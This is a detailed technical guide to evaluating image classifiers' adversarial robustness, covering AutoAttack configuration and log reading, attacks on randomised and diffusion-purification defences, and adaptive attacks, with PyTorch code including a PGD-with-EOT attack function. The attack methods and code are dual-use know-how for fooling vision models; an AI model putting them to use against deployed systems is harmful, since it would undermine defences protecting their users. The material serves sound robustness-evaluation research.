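AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so mistakes usually come from how the evaluator prepares the model and the images. Many of these mistakes don't stop the program, which still prints a score that looks normal.

### Preparing the model and the images

The evaluator first puts the model in evaluation mode, because AutoAttack doesn't do this itself. In training mode, dropout turns off units at random, and batch normalisation rescales each image using the other images in its batch. The model's prediction for an image can then depend on the rest of the batch.

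Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, because AutoAttack measures ε on that scale and clips altered images to that range. Most networks also expect normalised inputs, with a mean subtracted and the result divided by a standard deviation. Normalisation belongs inside the model, after the attack has changed the pixels.

If the evaluator instead normalises the images beforehand, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, changing a normalised value by 8/255 changes the pixel by only 2/255, a quarter of the intended size. Clipping also damages the images. A dark pixel value of 0.1 becomes −1.6 after normalisation, and AutoAttack raises it to 0, which the network treats as mid-grey. The score could therefore be too high or too low.

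The model must return logits, without a final softmax layer to turn them into probabilities. In the earlier example with logits of 1,000, 800 and 500, the DLR loss is −0.4 and has a usable gradient. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax turns those logits into probabilities of exactly 1, 0 and 0. The DLR loss computed from them is −1, and its gradient is zero.

### The code

The package installs from the GitHub repository fra31/auto-attack. This example tests a PyTorch network `net` on CIFAR-10, where `mean` and `std` are the three-channel values used in training:

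```python
import torch
from torchvision import datasets, transforms
from autoattack import AutoAttack

class WithNormalisation(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, net, mean, std):
        super().__init__()
        self.net = net
        self.register_buffer('mean', torch.tensor(mean).view(1, 3, 1, 1))
        self.register_buffer('std', torch.tensor(std).view(1, 3, 1, 1))

    def forward(self, x):                             # x is between 0 and 1
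        return self.net((x - self.mean) / self.std)   # logits, no softmax

model = WithNormalisation(net, mean, std).cuda().eval()

data = datasets.CIFAR10('data', train=False, download=True,
                        transform=transforms.ToTensor())
images = torch.stack([x for x, _ in data])
labels = torch.tensor([y for _, y in data])

# Clean accuracy first
with torch.no_grad():
    correct = sum((model(x.cuda()).argmax(1) == y.cuda()).sum().item()
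                  for x, y in zip(images.split(250), labels.split(250)))
print(correct / len(labels))

adversary = AutoAttack(model, norm='Linf', eps=8/255,
                       version='standard', log_path='log.txt')
adversary.seed = 0
x_adv = adversary.run_standard_evaluation(images, labels, bs=250)
```

For ImageNette, the evaluator loads the validation images, then resizes and crops them before `ToTensor`. At 224×224, all 3,925 images take about 2.4 GB of memory, and AutoAttack makes a second copy. AutoAttack sends only one batch at a time to the GPU, so a smaller `bs` solves most GPU memory problems.

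The clean accuracy should match the figure from training. If it is much lower, the normalisation is probably wrong, or the labels are in a different order from the network's outputs. Starting an attack is pointless until this is fixed.

If the evaluator leaves out the `eps` argument, AutoAttack uses 0.3, which is a common limit for MNIST but more than nine times 8/255.

A full run can take many hours. Croce and colleagues report that one took 11.8 hours on a single Tesla V100 GPU for a WideResNet-28-10, a common size of CIFAR-10 network. The `state_path` option saves progress so an interrupted run can continue, but the resumed run returns only the adversarial examples it finds after the restart.

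### Which version to run

The `version` argument selects the attacks:

| Version | Attacks | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `standard` | APGD-CE (one run), APGD-T and FAB-T (nine targets each), Square Attack (5,000 queries) | Any score for publication or comparison |
| `plus` | The standard attacks, with five restarts for APGD-CE, and untargeted APGD-DLR and FAB with five restarts each | A second test when the standard result looks doubtful |
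| `custom` | The evaluator's choice of attacks and settings | Quick tests during development, and follow-up attacks |

A fourth version, `rand`, is for randomised models.

The standard version began using targeted attacks in August 2020, so an older AutoAttack score may come from a weaker set of attacks. The untargeted attacks it replaced are still in `plus`. For a ten-class model, `plus` needs about 17,500 passes through the network for each image that survives, compared with 9,700 for `standard`. The extra restarts are most likely to help where the starting point matters, as it seemed to on the MNIST models.

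The custom version can save a lot of time during development. For one analysis, Croce and colleagues ran only APGD-T, with three targets and 20 iterations per target. This took 60 iterations per image instead of 900, and the results differed from the full evaluation by less than 0.5% on average. An evaluator could use a test like this to compare training runs and keep the standard version for the final model.

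Custom runs don't inherit all the standard settings. For example, APGD-CE defaults to five restarts in a custom run but uses one in a standard run, so the evaluator should set the number explicitly.

Other libraries offer attacks under the same names. Torchattacks runs APGD for 10 steps by default, compared with 100 in AutoAttack. HEART's *How to Simulate AutoAttack* describes a tool called AutoAttack that bundles several attacks, or several settings of one attack. The name "AutoAttack" alone therefore doesn't identify the test, so a paper should give the implementation, version, norm, ε, number of images and any changed settings.

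### Reading the log

The log below is invented, but it follows the program's format. It shows a CIFAR-10 run on all 10,000 test images, without most of the lines for individual batches:

```text
using standard version including apgd-ce, apgd-t, fab-t, square.
initial accuracy: 88.40%
apgd-ce - 1/36 - 84 out of 250 successfully perturbed
...
robust accuracy after APGD-CE: 58.20% (total time 672.8 s)
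robust accuracy after APGD-T: 55.40% (total time 4514.2 s)
robust accuracy after FAB-T: 55.38% (total time 10180.6 s)
robust accuracy after SQUARE: 54.93% (total time 19822.5 s)
Warning: Square Attack has decreased the robust accuracy of 0.45%. ...
max Linf perturbation: 0.03137, nan in tensor: 0, max: 1.00000, min: 0.00000
robust accuracy: 54.93%
```

The initial accuracy is the clean accuracy. The model gets 1,160 images wrong before any attack, and AutoAttack sends the other 8,840 to APGD-CE in 36 batches. In the first batch, the attack succeeds on 84 of 250 images.

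APGD-CE succeeds on 3,020 images. If it barely lowers the accuracy, the evaluator should suspect a vanishing gradient or a mistake in the set-up, since even good defences misclassify many images under this attack.

APGD-T then succeeds on another 280 images, which lowers robust accuracy by 2.8 points. This is normal for an adversarially trained network. A drop of about 11 points, as on the network with obfuscated gradients that Melis, Scionis and colleagues tested, would suggest that the cross-entropy loss was a poor guide for the attack.

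FAB-T succeeds on only two more images, which is also normal. A larger drop in robust accuracy would mean that FAB-T's search for the smallest change had found adversarial examples that APGD-T missed, as happened with Wang and Zhang's model.

Only the 0.45-point drop after Square Attack is suspicious. Square Attack succeeded on 45 images that had survived three gradient-based attacks, so the true robust accuracy may be much lower than 54.93%.

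The line on the maximum perturbation can reveal set-up errors. It should show a maximum of 8/255 (0.03137), no invalid numbers ("nan"), and all pixel values between 0 and 1. If the evaluator normalised the images before the attack, clipping would push the maximum far above 8/255.

### The automatic warnings

Croce and Hein added automatic checks in September 2021 for cases where the standard version might not be suitable or sufficient:

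| Warning | What triggers it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | The same images give different outputs when the model runs again | Check that the model is in evaluation mode. If the defence is random by design, use `rand` |
| Softmax outputs | The outputs look like probabilities: between 0 and 1, with a sum of 1 | Return logits |
| Zero gradients | The gradient is exactly zero for some images | Look for a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, and attack through a smooth replacement (BPDA) |
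| Optimisation at test time | The model computes gradients while it classifies an image | Design an attack for this defence |
| Square Attack | Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points | Run Square Attack for longer, or design an attack for this defence |

Another check looks for too few classes for the DLR losses.

AutoAttack's warnings don't stop the run. The checks for random outputs, softmax outputs and test-time optimisation use only the first batch. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) calls the warning about random models "easy-to-miss" and notes that people run the standard version on such models without realising the problem. The evaluator should save the log and search it for the word "Warning".

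AutoAttack uses a single evaluation to decide whether an image is adversarial, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix*. If the model's outputs are random, the attack may therefore accept an image that the model misclassified once but usually classifies correctly.

The checks also miss some problems. Batch normalisation in training mode gives the same outputs each time it receives the same batch, so the check for randomness can pass even though the labels depend on the batch. A gradient can also be nonzero without being useful. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports strong gradient masking in fully differentiable models with no component expected to weaken the gradients. The Square Attack warning may still appear in such a case, but only if Square Attack succeeds on enough images.

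That last warning means less when there are fewer test images. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, Square Attack must succeed on at least 21 extra images to trigger it. On the current version of ImageNette it takes eight, and on a subset of 1,000 images only three. A warning from a small subset is weak evidence of gradient masking, but a good reason to repeat the test on more images.

### The defence behind the Square Attack warning

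The 0.2-point rule came from Xiao and colleagues' 2020 defence. Each layer of that defence keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the output changes abruptly. Its published robust accuracy was 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack, which ran after the gradient-based attacks, accounted for more than 10 points of that drop.

Since a black-box attack had beaten the white-box ones, Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The standard run had correctly shown that the published figure was far too high, but it had missed adversarial examples for about 11% of the images.

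They then built the warning into AutoAttack. RobustBench also has a leaderboard column that marks potentially unreliable AutoAttack results. When Croce and colleagues described the rule in 2021, they had marked only one entry, Xiao and colleagues' model.

The same follow-up takes only a few lines:

```python
adversary = AutoAttack(model, norm='Linf', eps=8/255, version='custom',
                       attacks_to_run=['square'], log_path='square.txt')
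adversary.square.n_restarts = 30
x_square = adversary.run_standard_evaluation(survivors, survivor_labels, bs=250)
```

Here `survivors` contains only the original images that survived the standard run. Leaving out the others saves a lot of time, because the attack may need 150,000 queries for each image that survives again. The accuracy in the log is a share of the survivors, so the evaluator calculates robust accuracy on the full test set by dividing the number of images that survive both runs by the size of that set.

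### Manual checks

A run without warnings can still be wrong, and a few short tests catch many of the remaining faults.

With a very large ε, accuracy should fall to zero. At ε = 1 under ℓ∞, an attacker can turn any image into any other. If a deterministic classifier gives at least two labels across all possible images, every test image has an adversarial example, and the classifier's true robust accuracy is zero. Any score above zero means the attack failed. A few hundred images are enough for this test.

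To check that the attack has converged, the evaluator can raise APGD's budget from 100 iterations to 1,000 on a subset, making sure that the code recalculates the checkpoints for the longer run. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, a fall in robust accuracy of more than about half a point would be surprising, because Croce and colleagues came close to the full result with only 60 iterations. A larger fall means that the standard run had not converged and its score is too high.

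A different random seed should change the score even less. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was never above 0.018 points, or about two images in 10,000. Melis, Scionis and colleagues turned off the random starting points, and the final result on their three adversarially trained networks changed by at most 0.1 points. If the score changes by much more than this, the evaluator should look for randomness in the model or misleading gradients.

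Retesting the saved images in `x_adv` in a different order and with a different batch size is another useful check. The accuracy should match the robust accuracy in the log, apart from an image or two that rounding may affect. A clear difference suggests that the predicted labels depend on the batch, the batch-normalisation fault that the automatic checks can miss.

Software versions can also affect the measured accuracy, especially for ImageNette, where the images need resizing. Croce and colleagues found that the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet model varied by up to 0.16% between versions of PyTorch and its image library, probably because of small differences in functions such as resizing. That is eight of their 5,000 images, which would rarely change the conclusion about a defence but can explain why two laboratories get slightly different scores.

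## Testing defences that use randomness or purification

Some defences distort each image at random, or add random noise and then remove it with an image generator. The same image can then get different labels on different runs, and AutoAttack can give a badly misleading score. Testing these defences requires averaging gradients, repeating predictions and often using a different attack.

### Why a random model upsets AutoAttack

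Let θ stand for the random choices a model makes on one run, and ŷ(*x*; θ) for the label it then gives to image *x*. The robust accuracy on *N* images is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \Pr_{\theta}\left[ \hat{y}(x_i + \delta;\, \theta) = y_i \right].$$

For each image, the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes a correct label least likely. If the model still labels the changed image correctly on 30% of runs, the image adds 0.3 to the sum, not 0 or 1.

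AutoAttack counts an attack as successful after a single wrong label and then stops attacking that image. *AutoAttackFix* identifies this as a fault. Suppose a model labels an unchanged image correctly on 95% of runs. Over 100 independent evaluations, about as many as one APGD run makes, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%, even if the attack has no effect.

This distorts the score in two ways. The log records a chance error as a successful attack, which makes the score too low. The attack also stops before it finds a change that works reliably, so the score is too high when the evaluator retests the saved images.

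Noise also interferes with the attacks. APGD halves its step size if the loss rises too rarely, and a noisy loss often falls by chance even when the attack is making progress. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a purification defence, suggests that randomness may disrupt this rule. FAB-T ends close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change in the model can restore the correct label. Square Attack keeps or rejects each patch after one noisy comparison.

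### Averaging gradients and replacing steps

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with noisy gradients by averaging them over several runs. If *t*(*x*; θ) is the randomly altered image, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[ L(f(t(x;\theta)),\, y) \right] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(t(x;\theta_j)),\, y).$$

Each θⱼ is a fresh random draw. Averaging 20 independent gradients reduces the noise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, and takes 20 times the computation.

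Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with a step *t* that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real step forwards to get *u* = *t*(*x*), but uses a smooth stand-in *t̃* when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),\, y) \approx J_{\tilde{t}}(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_u L(f(u),\, y) \Big|_{u = t(x)}.$$

Here *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the stand-in. The simplest stand-in is the identity, *t̃*(*x*) = *x*, which has a derivative of one. It can replace a step such as rounding pixel values to a few levels, which has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The classifier still receives the rounded image, but the gradient passes through as if there were no rounding. For more complicated steps, the attacker can train a small network to imitate the defence. An attack can combine BPDA with EOT when a defence is random and has steps without useful gradients.

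### AutoAttack's "rand" version

AutoAttack's `rand` version runs APGD-CE and untargeted APGD-DLR, averaging 20 gradients at each step. For their 2020 study of random models, Croce and Hein also adapted Square Attack to judge each patch by its average effect over 20 forward passes, and ran FAB only on the JEM models by Grathwohl and colleagues. They reported average accuracy over five runs. The CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 were:

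| Defence | Clean | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2019) | 82.39% | 51.48% | 45.56% |
| Yang and colleagues (2019), with adversarial training | 84.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| Yang and colleagues (2019), without it | 87.2% | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| Grathwohl and colleagues (2020), JEM-10 | 90.99% | 47.6% | 9.92% |
| Grathwohl and colleagues (2020), JEM-1 | 92.31% | 41.8% | 8.15% |
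| Grathwohl and colleagues (2020), JEM-0 | 92.82% | 19.8% | 6.36% |

For the three JEM models at ε = 4/255, AutoAttack also gave figures lower than the published ones, by 8.2 to 24.6 points. Randomness had little influence on these models, so Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 without averaging gradients and reused the adversarial examples on the other two. They averaged gradients only when attacking the defences by Wang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues.

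The study showed that the published scores were too high, but not how close the new scores were to the true values, because it did not compare them with scores from a stronger attack designed for random models.

### Random transformations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette

Sitawarin and colleagues made that comparison in 2022. They began with Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence by Raff and colleagues (2019) that applies many image transformations in random order. Its published robust accuracy was 24 times that of adversarial training, but the evaluation used BPDA with trained networks to approximate the transformations.

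Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT, trained it on ImageNette, and attacked it with PGD and EOT for 40 steps at ε = 16/255. They changed only the way the attack computed gradients:

| Version of BaRT | Clean | Trained stand-ins | Identity | Exact gradients where available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all transformations | 88.10% | 52.32% | 36.49% | 25.24% |
| Differentiable transformations only | 87.43% | 65.28% | 41.25% | 26.06% |

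The trained stand-ins worked worse than ignoring the transformations. One reason is that each output pixel of a stand-in network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while cropping and resizing a 224×224 image can move pixels much further. The networks were also trained on untransformed images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. In a long chain of transformations, one poor approximation can spoil the whole gradient. Every stand-in had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, so a close match in output does not guarantee a useful gradient.

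They then built the strongest defence they could from differentiable transformations, using an automatic search to tune it. The final ImageNette version drew 14 transformations at a time from 18 types, including blurring, noise, flips and JPEG compression. To classify an image, it transformed 20 copies at random, averaged the resulting class probabilities and chose the highest. They tested 1,000 images from each dataset, generated each adversarial example once, and measured accuracy on it over ten runs:

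| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNette, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack (standard) with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| Plain EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

On ImageNette, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, while the paper's own attack lowered it by almost 83. If every image that the model misclassified even once during the attack counts as an error, accuracy under AutoAttack still falls only to 77.34%. The `rand` version was weaker than the standard one. It left accuracy at 83.83% by that count and at 88.62% on repeated runs, almost the same as the clean accuracy.

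### What made the attack stronger

Plain EOT calculates a loss for each transformed copy and averages the losses. The new attack averages the logits and then applies the CW loss to the average.

One advantage of averaging the logits is that it gives every copy equal weight. With cross-entropy and two classes, each copy's gradient is weighted by the probability of the wrong class. If the correct logit leads by 6 on one copy and trails by 6 on another, the weights are 0.2% and 99.8%, so nearly all of the gradient comes from a copy that the classifier already gets wrong.

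This loss also produced less variable gradients. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after *T* steps is of order

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where σ measures the gradient noise. Halving σ therefore reduces the second term as much as taking four times as many steps. Real networks are not convex, but in these experiments the strongest attacks did have the least variable gradients.

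Two further changes to the attack helped. In a residual network, a skip connection carries each block's input around the block and adds it to the block's output. The first change halves the gradient that comes through the block but keeps all of the gradient from the skip connection, which reduces the variance. The second is aggregated momentum. Ordinary momentum smooths out noise, but the best share of earlier steps to keep varied between settings, so aggregated momentum keeps several running totals with different shares and moves along their average.

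The table gives ImageNette accuracy under versions of the attack without aggregated momentum:

| Attack | 200 steps, 5 samples | 200 steps, 10 samples | 200 steps, 20 samples | 800 steps, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain EOT | 74.81% | 74.46% | 76.06% | 71.70% |
| CW loss on averaged logits | 70.67% | 66.59% | 62.48% | 58.26% |
| The same, with the change to skip connections | 66.93% | 62.57% | 59.61% | 51.68% |

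An evaluator who tried only plain EOT would see no benefit from taking more samples and might conclude that the attack had converged with accuracy near 75%, although the true robust accuracy was at most about 6%. Aggregated momentum without the new loss reduced accuracy to 23%, so the optimiser accounts for much of the improvement.

The plain EOT baseline was weaker than it needed to be because it drew a new order of transformations for every sample, while the other attacks used one order for all samples within a step. Using one order per step in plain EOT reduced accuracy from 70.79% to 51.44%. The resulting gradient was biased but less noisy.

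Sitawarin and colleagues also compared the defence with adversarial training, and trained a version of it on adversarial examples from their own attack:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | ImageNette clean | ImageNette robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.10% | 0.00% | 95.41% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 81.90% | 45.30% | 78.25% | 37.10% |
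| TRADES | 81.26% | 46.89% | 87.43% | 33.19% |
| Random transformations | 81.12% | 29.91% | 89.04% | 6.34% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 80.69% | 41.30% | 88.83% | 8.68% |

Adversarial training alone was more robust than random transformations alone on both datasets. Combining them helped on CIFAR-10 but barely on ImageNette, probably because the 50-step attack used in training was too weak. The full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its results levelled off.

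### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise in small steps. A purification defence built on one first adds noise to the image:

$$x_{t} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\; \xi ,$$

where ξ is random Gaussian noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as *t* increases. The model then removes the noise step by step. One common sampler, DDPM, adds a little fresh noise at each of these steps, while another, DDIM, does not.

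A common choice is *t* = 100 out of 1,000, which with the usual schedule gives *x*ₜ ≈ 0.95*x* + 0.32ξ. Diffusion models normally use pixel values from −1 to 1, so on the scale from 0 to 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16, five times the usual limit of 8/255. That much noise can hide the content of the image as well as an attacker's changes. The model may then produce an image of a different class, which *NADD* (2026) calls purification error.

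To attack the whole defence, PGD needs a gradient through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, a leading defence, used the adjoint method to save memory. This method computes the gradient with a numerical solver, whose errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) proposed a surrogate process instead of the adjoint method. The attacker removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps and computes the gradient directly through this shorter chain. When Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 using PGD with EOT at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate.

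They also compared three attacks on DiffPure and two other purification defences, ADP and GDMP, using 512 images:

| Defence | BPDA | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 59.53% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | Not reported | 24.06% |

BPDA also failed to reveal differences between versions of the same defence. GDMP uses the original input to guide the denoising. Under BPDA, its accuracy was 75.23% without guidance, and 75.59% and 74.02% with two kinds of guidance. Under PGD with EOT, its accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, and 24.06% and 6.88% with it, so the guidance made GDMP much easier to attack.

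High accuracy under Square Attack is weak evidence that these defences are robust, because random outputs also disrupt the comparisons the attack relies on. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reports higher accuracy under Square Attack than under AutoAttack, and takes this as evidence that gradient masking did not affect the result. Lee and Kim's own purification defence kept 89.38% accuracy under Square Attack but 55.82% under PGD with EOT.

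The choice of attack can also reverse a comparison with adversarial training. Lee and Kim's defence scored 70.47% under AutoAttack, compared with 63.38% for an adversarially trained network by Gowal and colleagues (2021). Under PGD, with EOT for the purification defence, purification scored 55.82% and adversarial training scored 66.01%. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found the same pattern and noted that evaluations usually take the worst-case result. On worst-case results, the adversarially trained network leads by 7.6 points (63.38% to 55.82%).

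Purification did not help adversarially trained classifiers in Lee and Kim's tests. Adding it to one network by Gowal and colleagues lowered its accuracy under PGD from 69.03% to 58.24%.

### Later re-evaluations

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also questioned AutoAttack's reliability on these defences and used PGD with EOT. With 20 steps and one gradient sample per step, DiffPure kept 69.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ten samples per step reduced this to 55.96%, and 200 steps with 20 samples per step reduced it to 48.93%, which is within sampling error of Lee and Kim's 46.84%.

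Some scores for larger images may still be too high, because evaluators often use fewer attack steps to save time. Lee and Kim used 20 steps on ImageNet instead of 200. When Liu and colleagues tested a purification defence on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, accuracy fell from 46.92% with 20 steps and 10 samples to 35.31% with 200 steps and 20 samples.

*ADBM* gave AutoAttack full gradients and the same 20 EOT samples as PGD, but PGD was still much stronger under every threat model tested. Better gradients alone therefore do not make AutoAttack reliable for testing purification defences.

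A small test in *Keep It Real* again found that attacking through a trained stand-in network was ineffective. At ε = 8/255, this attack left a purification defence with 69% accuracy. Against a weaker version of the defence with only nine diffusion steps, the attack could use the full gradient, and accuracy averaged 28.1% over the attack's last 50 iterations.

Recent papers have mostly adopted PGD with EOT, but they still compute gradients differently. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and computes gradients through a surrogate process. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 steps, 20 samples and exact gradients, and also runs AutoAttack to compare with adversarial training. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) computes gradients through the diffusion model but not through an earlier filtering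 step that clips the gradients. An attack that ignores part of the defence may miss adversarial examples, so its scores are harder to trust.

### Whether randomness gives real robustness

Defenders can reply that the attacker doesn't know the random choices in advance, so the difficulty of predicting them is a genuine obstacle. Liu and colleagues tested how much purification depends on this. They attacked a DDPM purifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps and ten samples, and gave the attacker increasing knowledge of the noise:

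| What the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model, but none of the noise | 47.27% |
| Also the noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Also the noise in the denoising steps, but not the starting noise | 35.25% |
| All the noise | 16.80% |

Most of the robustness disappeared once the attacker knew all the noise. Liu and colleagues concluded that the purifier is poor at removing adversarial changes and relies mainly on keeping the attacker from finding the best direction of attack.

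They still regard this as real robustness. When they built one change to work against 128 known sets of noise, it raised the loss much less than a change built for a single set. This suggests that no single change works well against every set. But they used only a one-step attack on 128 images, and an attack with more steps might find a better common change.

Lee and Kim combined the predictions from many purification runs, which removes much of the randomness from the final label. Clean accuracy rose, by 8.17 points in one case, and robust accuracy stayed about the same. This is some further evidence that part of the robustness does not depend on the randomness of a single run, assuming the attack on the combined model was strong enough.

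The benefit also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a model labels an adversarial example correctly on 70% of independent runs, it has only a 17% chance of labelling it correctly five times in a row. A score based on single predictions measures robustness to an attacker with one attempt. An attacker who can predict the random number generator's output is closer to the case in the last row of the table.

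Liu and colleagues propose strengthening purification by making its gradients more variable, so that EOT needs more samples. So if the number of samples is fixed, part of any measured gain could come from a weaker attack. The evidence for their other proposal, training the diffusion model on adversarial changes, is more convincing. This training raised DiffPure's accuracy under the 200-step attack from 48.93% to 55.76%, and in tests on other purifiers it also helped when the attacker knew all the noise.

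### A procedure for random defences

1. Attack the complete defence with exact gradients. Use BPDA only for steps without a useful gradient, and try the identity as well as a trained stand-in. If a purifier needs too much memory, use a surrogate process with fewer denoising steps.
2. Run PGD with 20 EOT samples and 200 steps. Use the CW loss on averaged logits, with momentum, and don't stop at the first wrong label.
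3. On a subset of about 500 images, double the number of samples and then the number of steps. Keep going until neither lowers accuracy by more than about a point. Try another loss or momentum setting too, since plain EOT levelled off at the wrong value on ImageNette.
4. Run the `rand` version of AutoAttack as a second test, then measure accuracy on the images it saves with fresh random draws.
5. Classify every final image at least ten times and report the average accuracy.

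This function covers the second step for an ℓ∞ attack. It assumes that each call to `model` makes one new random draw and returns logits:

```python
def pgd_eot(model, x, y, eps=8/255, steps=200, n=20, mu=0.9):
    adv = (x + torch.empty_like(x).uniform_(-eps, eps)).clamp(0, 1)
    v = torch.zeros_like(x)
    for _ in range(steps):
        adv.requires_grad_(True)
        logits = sum(model(adv) for _ in range(n)) / n
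        right = logits.gather(1, y[:, None]).squeeze(1)
        wrong = logits.scatter(1, y[:, None], float('-inf')).max(1).values
        grad, = torch.autograd.grad((wrong - right).sum(), adv)
        v = mu * v + grad.sign()
        adv = adv.detach() + (eps / 40) * v
        adv = torch.max(torch.min(adv, x + eps), x - eps).clamp(0, 1)
    return adv
```

The function uses ordinary momentum, so the evaluator should try several values of `mu` and the step size.

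With 20 samples and 200 steps, the attack makes 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes per image, and each pass through a purifier runs the diffusion model several times. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight RTX 4090 GPUs to attack 1,024 images at 224×224. At that rate, attacking the current ImageNette validation set would take about 27 days, so most evaluators will have to use a subset.

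Repeated predictions reduce the error from the model's randomness. With *N* images and *r* independent predictions for each, the 95% margin from this source is at most

$$\pm\, \frac{0.98}{\sqrt{N r}} .$$

For 1,000 images and ten predictions per image, that is just under one percentage point. The choice of images adds a separate error of up to about 3 points, which more predictions per image cannot reduce.

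When several attacks produce candidates for the same image, the evaluator should choose among them with one set of predictions and calculate the score with another. Suppose a model is right half the time on each of two candidates. If the evaluator runs it five times on each, picks the candidate with the lower accuracy and reports that accuracy, the result will average about 38% instead of 50%. Reporting the lowest accuracy from a noisy attack causes a similar error. In the *Keep It Real* test, the lowest accuracy was 21.9% and the average was 28.1%.

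The report should state the norm and ε, the numbers of images, steps, EOT samples and repeated predictions, and how the attack computed gradients. It should also state whether the defence classifies from one random run or averages several, since this changes the model under test. The main result should be the lowest average accuracy from any attack, with the other attacks' results beside it.

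## Attacks fitted to one defence, and stronger automatic attacks

AutoAttack can misjudge deterministic defences as well as randomised ones, because a deterministic defence can score too high if it happens to block the attacks in the set. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. Other researchers have tried to strengthen automatic attacks, which would leave fewer defences needing an adaptive one.

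### How a defence can beat a fixed set

Standard attacks produce adversarial examples with recognisable features. PGD pushes an image far into the wrong class, so the classifier becomes unusually confident in the wrong label. Attacks that minimise the change to an image stop close to the boundary between two classes, where a little random noise can restore the correct label. Roth and colleagues (2019) built a detector for both signs, which adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits change more than they would for an ordinary photograph. They reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

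Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the detector with a different loss. They picked a real image from another class and used PGD to match its logits, which are neither overconfident nor close to a boundary. The simpler version of the detector then caught only 17% of the adversarial examples. After they averaged gradients over the noise, it caught none, and every image still fooled the classifier. The detector had recognised features typical of certain attacks without making adversarial examples rarer.

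A designer can unintentionally tailor a defence to an attack. Someone who tries many versions of a defence and keeps the one with the highest AutoAttack score will favour anything that raises the score, including a blocked gradient.

### Building an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the original papers had already tried some adaptive attack, but often one that had broken an earlier defence, with no change to suit the new one. All thirteen defences proved much weaker than claimed. The defences themselves are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still the standard one:

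1. Read the code and work out which part of the defence stops ordinary attacks.
2. Remove that part when computing gradients, or replace it with a smooth stand-in (BPDA).
3. Choose a loss that is easy to optimise and reaches its highest values only when the attack succeeds.
4. Run the attack, look at how the loss behaves, and revise the attack.

The part of a defence that blocks attacks can be trivial. One of the thirteen defences ended by computing log(exp(*y*)), which mathematically equals *y* but makes the gradient numerically unstable. Removing that step was enough to break the defence.

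The third step matters because the model can still label an image correctly when the loss is high, as in the earlier frog example. Tramèr and colleagues found several evaluations in which even the highest possible loss would not have guaranteed a wrong label.

Their attack on Xiao and colleagues' defence, which prompted AutoAttack's Square Attack warning, shows the fourth step. The original paper claimed 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, after PGD runs of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate without reliably getting worse for the classifier. They plotted the loss near a few clean images and found flat stretches with sudden jumps between them. The gradient describes only the flat stretch around the image, so it gives no information about the next jump.

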